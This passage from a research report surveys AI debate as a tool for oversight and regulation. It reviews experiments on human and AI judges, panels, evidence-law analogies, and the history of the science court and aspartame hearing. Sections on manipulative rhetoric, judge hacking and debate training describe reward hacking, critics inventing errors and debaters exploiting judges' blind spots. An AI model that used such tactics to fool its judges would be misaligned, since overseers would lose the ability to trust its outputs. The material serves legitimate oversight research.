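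These gains depended on the quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. AI judges who could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% for those who only heard a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues also found that reading worked better than debate, even for their weakest judge, on three sets of questions about a text hidden from judges in the debates. A regulator may therefore gain more from the power to obtain a developer's test records than from a debate about them, if someone has time to read the records.

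### Debates with nothing hidden

A more capable AI system will often be better at reasoning from facts that the judge can also see. Kenton and colleagues tested this on questions in mathematics, science and logic, with four AI models as judges and the strongest of the four as both debaters. Debate still beat assigned consultancy. Its advantage over the judge working alone was small or absent:

- The weakest judge did better alone.
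- Of the two intermediate judges, one did better with debate and the other showed no significant difference.
- The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

The result for the weakest judge fits Irving and Askell's conjecture. The result for the strongest has a different explanation, which is that a judge gains little from debaters with no more knowledge than it has.

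Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the model choose its answer. With a single adviser, judges were equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges accepted right answers a little less often and wrong ones much less often. This suggests that the opponent helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and didn't just make them harder to convince. But overall accuracy did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

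Those findings are compatible because the model was usually right. On the questions without a hidden text or image, it chose the correct answer 84% of the time. Suppose it answers 100 such questions, and an opponent changes the judge's decisions like this:

| | Right answers accepted (of 84) | Wrong answers accepted (of 16) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 76 | 14 | 78 |
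| Adviser and opponent | 67 | 8 | 75 |

The judge is now much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it makes more mistakes overall because there are so many right answers it can wrongly reject. A regulator worried mainly about wrong approvals might still prefer the result in the second row.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when a critic helps a weak judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles whose solutions a computer could check. One AI model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge heard only the first model, as in open consultancy.

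Their main measure gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. The table shows how many points the critic added to that score and how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
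|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones as before, which suggests they got better at telling the two apart. One judge, Opus 4.5, had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and its main change was to accept more of them.

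Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objection as a claim to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so the benefit may require a minimum level of ability. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not separate the two conditions from general capability. The first gain in the table also halved, to 7.3 points, when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

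Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges changed no more than 6% of verdicts in the pairs that benefited. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In the human debates of 2023, by contrast, stopping after one round was a common source of error. The AI results may reflect how little current models add when they reply to each other.

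### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges in October 2026, using debates about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the 507 human participants started with a correct general belief about the topic, and the rest started with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

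| Arrangement for human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | no |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | yes |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |

This was a harder test than the reading experiments, because people had no hidden text to ask about and often began with a mistaken belief. Debate still helped them, but the improvement was modest, and guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50% accuracy. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. It finished about nine points ahead, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

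More confident judges were right more often, as Khan and colleagues had also found. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter were that confident. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for closer review, but that would be most cases.

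AI judges read the same kind of debates with mixed results:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues therefore also told AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly when assigned a true belief, but when assigned a false one, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% afterwards. Some other models with false beliefs became more accurate, most clearly Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The experiment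 may partly have measured obedience, because the judges had instructions to keep to their assigned view but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason.

If judges need a minimum level of ability, as Irving and Askell suggest, that ability cannot simply be knowledge of the subject. People started with less knowledge than Gemma-3-4B, yet they improved while the model got much worse. Irving and Askell distinguished skill at judging arguments from subject knowledge. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap between debater and judge may also matter, and that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large. They regard this as tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. The suggestion also does not easily explain why people did well.

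People did worse in another experiment published that month. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. The test was severe because one side used deliberately manipulative rhetoric in most debates, and the other suspect was the innocent character readers most often thought guilty.

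Liu and colleagues attribute the 22-point difference to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges towards such evidence might help, although better judges may just have been more likely to notice it.

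### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, by which majority voting improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time. Three judges whose mistakes are unrelated will reach the right majority verdict 64.8% of the time if each is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

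Carro and colleagues got their best results with human judges when they pooled the judges' answers into a vote. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence worked best, with 65.3% of verdicts correct after the debate. They calculated these results from answers participants had already given, so voting added no new evidence that debate works, but it may be an easy way to get more accurate verdicts from a debate.

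Group discussion did not improve accuracy. People who met in small groups after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. When people deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

AI judges tended to go along with the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree made this worse, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during deliberation. Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three.

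Mixed panels did better. When Carro and colleagues put different AI models on a panel of seven and gave them different personas, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment cannot show whether the models or the personas made the difference.

A majority vote among AI judges may add little accuracy even when the judges don't deliberate. *SLMJury* (2026) reports tests in which small AI models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, because the leading models mostly made the same mistakes. Three judges as accurate as the best one would reach about 97% by majority vote if their mistakes were unrelated. A regulator who uses a panel of AI judges would therefore need to find out how often they are wrong together, as well as how often each is wrong.

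### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

Jiang and colleagues proposed replacing debate with a collaborative procedure called disagreement resolution, which they based on mediation. It begins with two different AI models that have given different answers to a question:

1. Each model explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the crux, the specific point on which the disagreement turns.
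3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker AI judge reads the exchange and decides.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on about 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. In the debate version, neither model could change its answer. They also tested a version in which the judge read separate arguments from both models, with no exchange between them.

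| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better here than choosing between the two models at random. Disagreement resolution was 12.9 points better on average, but the margin was 21.3 points for one pair of models and only 4.3 for the other. It did slightly worse than always following the more accurate model. An overseer may not know in advance which model is more accurate, but the models' track records on questions with known answers could be a good guide.

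The judge had little effect on the outcome in disagreement resolution. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers that were checked. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the models agreed on the right answer, and they often agreed on a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". It is a serious weakness for oversight because a judge who sees two experts agree has no warning that the answer is wrong.

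They also assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. If a model is fundamentally dishonest, they expect disagreement resolution and debate to be similarly vulnerable. The assumption may be reasonable when the overseer trusts the models and wants the best answer to a hard question, but it is much less reasonable when the overseer is trying to find out whether one of them can be trusted. Choosing models from different developers, as Jiang and colleagues did, should make shared mistakes less likely but would not remove the problem.

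Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate also disappeared with better judges. For one pair of models, it did 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones. This fits the idea that debate needs a judge with some ability.

### Comparison with jurors

AI judges and human jurors both rely heavily on agreement between experts. The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's study had good reason to trust two experts who agreed, because the experts had opposite interests. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' study almost always accepted what the models agreed on, but agreement between models that are trying to agree doesn't give judges that reason to trust it.

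Opposing experts often make jurors more sceptical of sound and flawed testimony alike. Elasky and colleagues' critics had a better effect, perhaps because they were free to agree. If a critic accepts good solutions and objects to bad ones, the judge can learn something from the fact that it objected. An expert hired to oppose, or a debater with an assigned side, will object in either case, so the judge must work out whether the objection is sound. Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. Their results therefore support independent review more directly than they support a contest between partisans.

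Jurors can also see witnesses and may spend days on a case, while judges of AI debates usually read a few hundred words. Jurors discuss the evidence before they give a verdict, and many criminal juries must be unanimous or nearly so. Carro and colleagues found no benefit from discussion among people, but their groups talked for ten minutes at most. The harm from forced agreement appeared only in panels of identical AI models, which are a poor guide to how twelve different people would behave.

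Most debate experiments measure discrimination better than the juror experiments do, because the judge has to choose between two answers, one of which is right, and becoming more suspicious of everyone does not help. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge has to decide how far to trust a single adviser, and a judge who always or never believes the consultant will be right half the time. Debate spares the judge that decision, which may explain some of its advantage over consultancy.

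A regulator does face that decision, because it must accept or reject a single claim, that a system is safe enough, without knowing how often such claims are true. The closest experiments are Elasky and colleagues' and the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, which measured separately how judges treated right and wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues used a critic who was free to agree, while Kenton and colleagues used an opponent who had to object. Neither study compared the two kinds of opponent on the same claims, so these experiments cannot show which kind helps a judge more.

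## Misleading arguments and the rules meant to stop them

A debater who cannot win on the facts may still win by exploiting a judge's mistakes. Courts try to prevent this partly through the law of evidence, which determines which facts advocates may present to a jury and for what purpose. AI debate has few such rules so far.

### How evidence law limits advocates

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts, begin by letting almost everything in. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule excludes it, and most of the law consists of such exceptions:

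- Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when its value as proof is small compared with the danger that it will mislead, confuse or unfairly prejudice the jury, or waste time. The danger must substantially outweigh the value.
- Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party uses to prove that the statement is true. A witness might report that a neighbour saw the car speeding. Courts generally exclude such reports, with many exceptions, because nobody can cross-examine the neighbour.
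- Character evidence is generally inadmissible as proof that a person acted in character. A prosecutor usually cannot argue that the accused has stolen before and so probably stole this time.
- An expert may testify only if the judge first finds that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case.

Many of these rules assume that lay judges give some kinds of evidence too much weight. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of a defendant's guilt at 50%, and an old conviction should raise the odds of guilt by a fifth, which would bring the probability to about 55%. If jurors give the conviction too much weight and multiply the odds by five, they will put the probability at 83%. Hiding the conviction makes their estimate more accurate, because it will be about 5 points too low instead of nearly 30 too high.

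That reasoning fails if jurors would have given the conviction roughly the right weight, because hiding it then only deprives them of a useful fact. Protecting jurors this way also requires someone who can tell good evidence from bad. In Chorn and Kovera's study, the quality of an expert's test did not affect whether judges admitted the expert, so those judges could not have protected a jury from a poor test.

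### Borrowing the rules for AI debate

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, proposed using evidence law as a model for AI debate. Courts decide high-stakes disputes and have long experience of the arguments that mislead juries. The post suggested that developers could train debaters to avoid such arguments, or that a mediator could remove them before the judge sees the debate. An accompanying summary called the idea sensible but warned that rules designed for questions such as guilt may not suit other subjects.

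Some debate experiments already use a rule of this kind. The reading-comprehension debates used marked quotations, and *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls these certified quotes. Like the hearsay rule, they discourage a judge from relying on a report that nobody can check, but debaters could still make unsupported claims in their own words.

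The rule on character evidence would transfer less well. A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system would probably want to know how the developer's earlier systems behaved and whether its earlier safety claims proved true. The reasons for keeping a defendant's past from a jury apply much less to a company's products.

One reader of the post questioned whether the rules of evidence had developed to help courts find the truth. The reader suggested that the rules might have changed to serve the legal system's other purposes, and that the people who changed them might have been wrong about what misleads a jury. The author replied that truth is the stated aim and explains most of the rules, but accepted that some serve other ends. For example, a client's conversations with a lawyer stay private to protect their relationship, even when disclosing them would reveal what happened.

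*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) uses this distinction to sort the rules. Intrinsic rules, such as Rule 403, exclude evidence to make verdicts more accurate. Extrinsic rules exclude it for some other reason, whatever the effect on accuracy. The ban on using settlement offers as evidence has both kinds of justification. An offer may show only that a party wanted to end the dispute, and parties would make fewer offers if a jury might later hear about them.

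If designers of AI debates copied the extrinsic rules, they would give up accuracy to protect interests that may not exist in those debates. A regulator could have its own reasons to keep true information out of a hearing, such as to protect trade secrets or avoid publicising ways to misuse a system, but it would need to weigh those reasons separately.

### Whether people can ignore what they have heard

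When a jury hears inadmissible evidence, for example because a witness blurts it out, the judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants, found that the evidence still had a small effect on verdicts, in the direction it pointed, despite this instruction. Jurors were more likely to comply if the judge explained the ruling. When lawyers disputed a piece of evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute seemed to draw attention to the evidence and increase its influence.

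Many courts assume that judges are better at this than jurors. Wistrich and his co-authors tested the assumption by giving trial judges seven invented cases. The judges had difficulty disregarding:

- the amount a party had demanded in settlement talks;
- a confidential conversation between a client and a lawyer;
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim;
- the criminal record of a person bringing a lawsuit;
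- information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing.

These facts affected decisions even when the judges had themselves ruled them inadmissible.

The judges did much better in two situations. They could ignore what police had found in a search when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it, and they could ignore a statement that police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 20.7% of judges who knew about a suppressed statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

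Wistrich and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why disregarding information is hard. People may not want to disregard it, particularly if they think it is true and important. Trying not to think about something can also keep it in mind. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear reported thinking of it more than once a minute.

Finally, information can change how a person understands everything that follows. Wistrich and his co-authors quote a paragraph about arranging things into piles that makes little sense until the reader learns that it describes washing clothes. After that, nobody can read it without thinking of laundry. A misleading statement early in a debate could similarly affect how the judge reads the honest debater's reply, even if the judge later accepts that the statement was misleading.

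Motivation may explain part of the difference between judges and jurors. Judges did well when ignoring evidence meant upholding a constitutional right. Jurors were worse at ignoring evidence against a defendant when they were told to ignore it because the police had obtained it illegally. Judges are more likely to care about the rule against using such evidence, while jurors may see it as a technicality that lets a guilty person go free.

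These results favour the mediator over an instruction to the judge. Wistrich and his co-authors recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not decide the same case. They also prefer juries to judges sitting alone, because a judge can keep information from jurors but has to see it to rule on it. This separation is easier in AI debate, where statements usually pass through software as text and a mediator can stop one before the judge reads it. But an official who both screens the arguments and decides the case would have the same problem as a judge sitting alone.

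A mediator also has to recognise misleading arguments, which may be as hard as judging the debate. If the mediator is an AI model, debaters may learn to get misleading arguments past it. A mediator that is too strict may remove a valid warning because it resembles a forbidden argument.

### Rhetoric that changes verdicts

Rules about which facts debaters may use do not control how they present those facts. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, both sides had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four kinds of manipulative rhetoric. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

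On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise have persuaded half the judges would have persuaded about 59%. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only a fraction of the participants saw each kind, so the experiment cannot establish which kinds work or whether some work better than others.

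Only about 30% of the judges correctly identified the manipulative side. Of those, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the other judges. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But the researchers asked about it only after the verdict, and judges who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it manipulative.

The experiment may overstate the danger, because Liu and his co-authors kept only manipulative versions that had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulative side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never pointed out the manipulation to the judge, even though debate relies on opponents to do so. The result shows that having an opponent is not enough protection by itself, but it doesn't show how much an opponent who responded to the manipulation would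 help.

AI models are already more persuasive than very skilled people, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and earned bonuses for success. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

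That study measured how attitudes changed on policy questions, which may have no correct answer, and nobody argued the other side. It provides little evidence about who would win a debate between an honest AI system and a dishonest one, since both could be equally persuasive. In Khan's reading experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The comparison in the attitude study is more worrying for a hearing in which a company uses a capable AI system to make its case and the opposing side has only human advocates.

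Some features of a debate that can mislead a judge are easier to control than rhetoric. In their 2025 experiments on contested questions, Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had a significant advantage when AI debaters took turns, and that models preferred to argue for positions that matched the judge's described character rather than their own prior beliefs. In later experiments, they therefore had both debaters speak at the same time in each round, with neither knowing what the judge believed beforehand. Software can enforce both rules without anyone deciding whether an argument is misleading.

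Liu and his co-authors suggest giving judges a checklist for assessing the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they vote. The idea comes from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich's later work on real judges. Nobody had yet tested it in AI debates of this kind.

### Debaters who look for a judge's blind spots

An experiment that averages over many debates may underestimate how well a dishonest debater could do against a particular judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards points where the judge makes systematic errors. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking in a paper on debates that repeatedly break a question into smaller ones.

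Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of simple claims and always makes the same mistakes. If a dishonest debater can end the debate on any of 20 unrelated claims, there is about a 64% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. A debater who knows the judge well enough can choose that claim.

Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If three judges are each wrong about 5% of claims and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about only 0.7%, and the debater's chance of finding such a claim falls to about 14%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the chance stays at 64%, so variety among the judges matters more than their number.

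The 2026 experiments by Carro's group partly support this. When the panel consisted of copies of one AI model and most of them had the same false belief, a majority vote preserved the error. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one 27.8% of the time, while those with the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time. But the debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that the panel would get wrong, so the experiments did not test a jury against the kind of opponent that concerns Voudouris.

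### Whether training with a critic protects the judge

A developer who trains a model by rewarding it for a judge's approval runs the same risk on a larger scale. The model tries many approaches, and training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including answers that are wrong but convincing. Researchers call this reward hacking. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that it can happen even when a model learns from its own verdicts, because those verdicts are unreliable without a correct answer to compare against.

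An opponent could reduce the problem by pointing out errors the judge would otherwise miss, or make it worse by also learning to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75.

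In the debate version, a critic commented on the solution before the judge voted. The critic received the share the solver did not, in this case 0.25. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because an overseer of harder work would not have the answers.

They measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If the judge accepts *a* right answers and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong answers and *d* right ones, then

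MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √[(*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The following invented figures, for 100 solutions of which 70 are right, show what reward hacking looks like:

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | All answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 | 9 | 72% | 0.61 |
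| After | 68 | 24 | 92% | 0.29 |

The model solves no more problems than before, but the judge has become much worse at spotting its mistakes. The judge now approves far more of its work, so the model appears to have improved greatly.

Something similar happened in the ordinary version of the experiment. The judge's approval kept rising while its MCC and the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held up after reaching its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

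| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers known | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so does not know when to stop training.

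They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which suggests that longer debates help most when the judge has trouble working out the answer on its own.

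In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore the instruction during training, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. Kenton and his co-authors call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change as easily.

The critic protected the judge only because the researchers limited what it could write. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Courts also limit the length of written arguments, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence that wastes time. But a short limit may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and his co-authors think that, with current models, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless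 developers restrict them.

Telling the critic to be fair did not work. One set of instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, while another asked for the strongest case against the solver. After training, critics behaved the same way under both. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. With the weakened judge, they also learned to invent errors. This suggests that instructions may not keep an opponent impartial if it is rewarded for winning.

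Training seems to be an important part of that problem. Elasky and colleagues, whose critics were not trained to win, found that fabricated objections were very rare on puzzles (0.8% to 1.7%) and somewhat more common on programming problems (3.0% to 10.7%). In a training experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and his co-authors discuss, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge came to reject more of the correct solutions. That outcome might be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but not to a regulator who has to rely on the verdict.

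The DeepMind results also come from mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer. Kenton and his co-authors expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on questions that involve values or have no clear answer, as many safety questions do. Even in mathematics, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The difficulty lay in persuading the judge, since a critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately.

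## Assigned opponents in other fields of regulation

Regulators used opponents long before anyone proposed AI debate. Some assign an opponent to argue against an applicant or against a reviewer's provisional view. Others let outsiders who object to a decision take that role.

In real regulatory cases, usually no one knows the right answer, so it is easier to tell from the evidence whether an opponent changed a decision than whether the new decision was better.

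| Institution | Who opposes | What the opponent may see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science court (proposed in the US) | Scientists who argue each side | The other side's factual claims and evidence | Scientists from neighbouring fields, on the facts only |
| US food additive hearing, 1980 | Outside objectors | The company's studies, in the agency's files | Three outside scientists, whom the head of the agency could overrule |
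| US utility rate cases | A state consumer advocate | Everything the utility files | A state commission |
| European merger cases | Officials from outside the case team | The case file | The European Commission |
| US surveillance court | Outside lawyers with security clearance | The application and other material the court considers relevant | A judge |
| US nuclear licensing | People whom the licence may affect | Documents that the other parties must disclose | A licensing board, then the commissioners |
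| Financial models in US banks | The bank's own reviewers | The model and its documentation | The bank's managers |

### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that the government create an institution to settle the scientific facts in policy disputes. Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. The new institution's judges would decide scientific questions and leave moral and political ones to others. Nobody would be both judge and advocate, and the judges would publish their results. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. Journalists called it the science court.

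In 1976 a task force set up by President Ford's administration, with Kantrowitz as chair, worked out a procedure:

1. Interested groups apply to argue a side, and the court selects advocates much as a government agency selects contractors.
2. Each side states the facts it relies on.
3. The other side accepts or disputes each statement.
4. The advocates argue about the disputed statements before the judges and cross-examine each other.
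5. The judges publish the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of the points on which they could make no finding.

The judges would be scientists with no involvement in the field under dispute. According to *Science Court Experiment*, they would make no policy recommendations, and their findings would help non-scientists make informed decisions. A lay official or legislature would therefore still decide what to do. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, gave an example in *The Science Court* (1993). The judges might decide how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but not how many a society should accept in return for electricity.

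About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Jurs also records many objections:

- Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions are important is already a political judgment.
- Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge a dispute would already have firm views on it. Kantrowitz hoped to reduce this problem by taking judges from neighbouring fields.
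- Abraham Sofaer argued that adversarial procedure puts fair process ahead of finding the truth.
- Others feared that people would treat the findings as final, and that scientists with minority views would lose funding.

The full experiment never took place. In early 1977 the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed to take part. President Carter's new administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz maintained that the threat of a science court had helped in another dispute, over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, by getting the two sides to talk. Professional societies then changed their advice.

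Mazur and Kantrowitz ran some small trials at universities. In one, Mazur asked two scientists who believed that power lines were a health hazard to list their factual claims, and sent the list to scientists who disagreed. These critics called the claims vague and untestable. The first two scientists rewrote them, and the critics found the new list much better. Both sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never communicated directly about their disagreements.

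Mazur concluded from these trials that opposing experts disagree about fewer facts than they think. The remaining disagreements always required more data to settle. Mazur therefore came to think that the court did not need judges, and that a referee could simply help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. Such a document would resemble the joint reports that opposing experts write before concurrent testimony in Australian and Canadian courts.

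Mazur also considered Casper's objection refuted, because it had always been possible to ask factual questions separately from policy ones. One could ask whether chemicals leaking from the Love Canal waste site had made the neighbours ill, for instance, without asking what the government should do for them. But this answers only part of the objection, because two sides may agree on a question's wording and still disagree about whether it is the question that matters.

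In every trial, only the side that was losing the political fight wanted to take part. A voluntary contest is therefore likely to fail when one side is happy with things as they are. This evidence is limited because the trials were informal and Mazur had helped design the proposal, but the Minnesota negotiations also failed because the parties would not agree to take part.

### The hearing on aspartame

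The nearest thing to a real science court was a hearing on the artificial sweetener aspartame. In July 1974, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an application from the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, to use it in dry foods. John Olney, a professor of psychiatry who had studied the effects of similar substances on animals' brains, objected, as did James Turner, a lawyer acting with a consumer group. The law entitled them to a formal hearing, so Searle could not simply refuse to take part.

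According to GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by the investigative office of the US Congress, the objectors gave up the formal hearing in return for a public board of inquiry of three scientists from outside the FDA. The objectors, Searle and the FDA's food safety bureau each nominated five people, and the FDA's acting head chose one from each list.

The board did not meet until 1980, mainly because FDA investigators had found problems in Searle's research. The FDA suspended the approval in 1975, before Searle began selling aspartame, and had 15 of the company's studies audited. The auditors finished in 1978 and concluded that the studies were authentic.

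While preparing for the hearing that year, Olney read aspartame studies in the FDA's files and found a new problem. Twelve of 320 rats that had eaten aspartame had brain tumours, compared with none of 120 that had not. Olney could not have raised this without access to the files. The food safety bureau did not share his concern, but the FDA's head, the Commissioner, added brain tumours to the hearing's agenda.

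FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the Commissioner's final decision, explains that the law placed the burden of proof on Searle, which had to show a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless.

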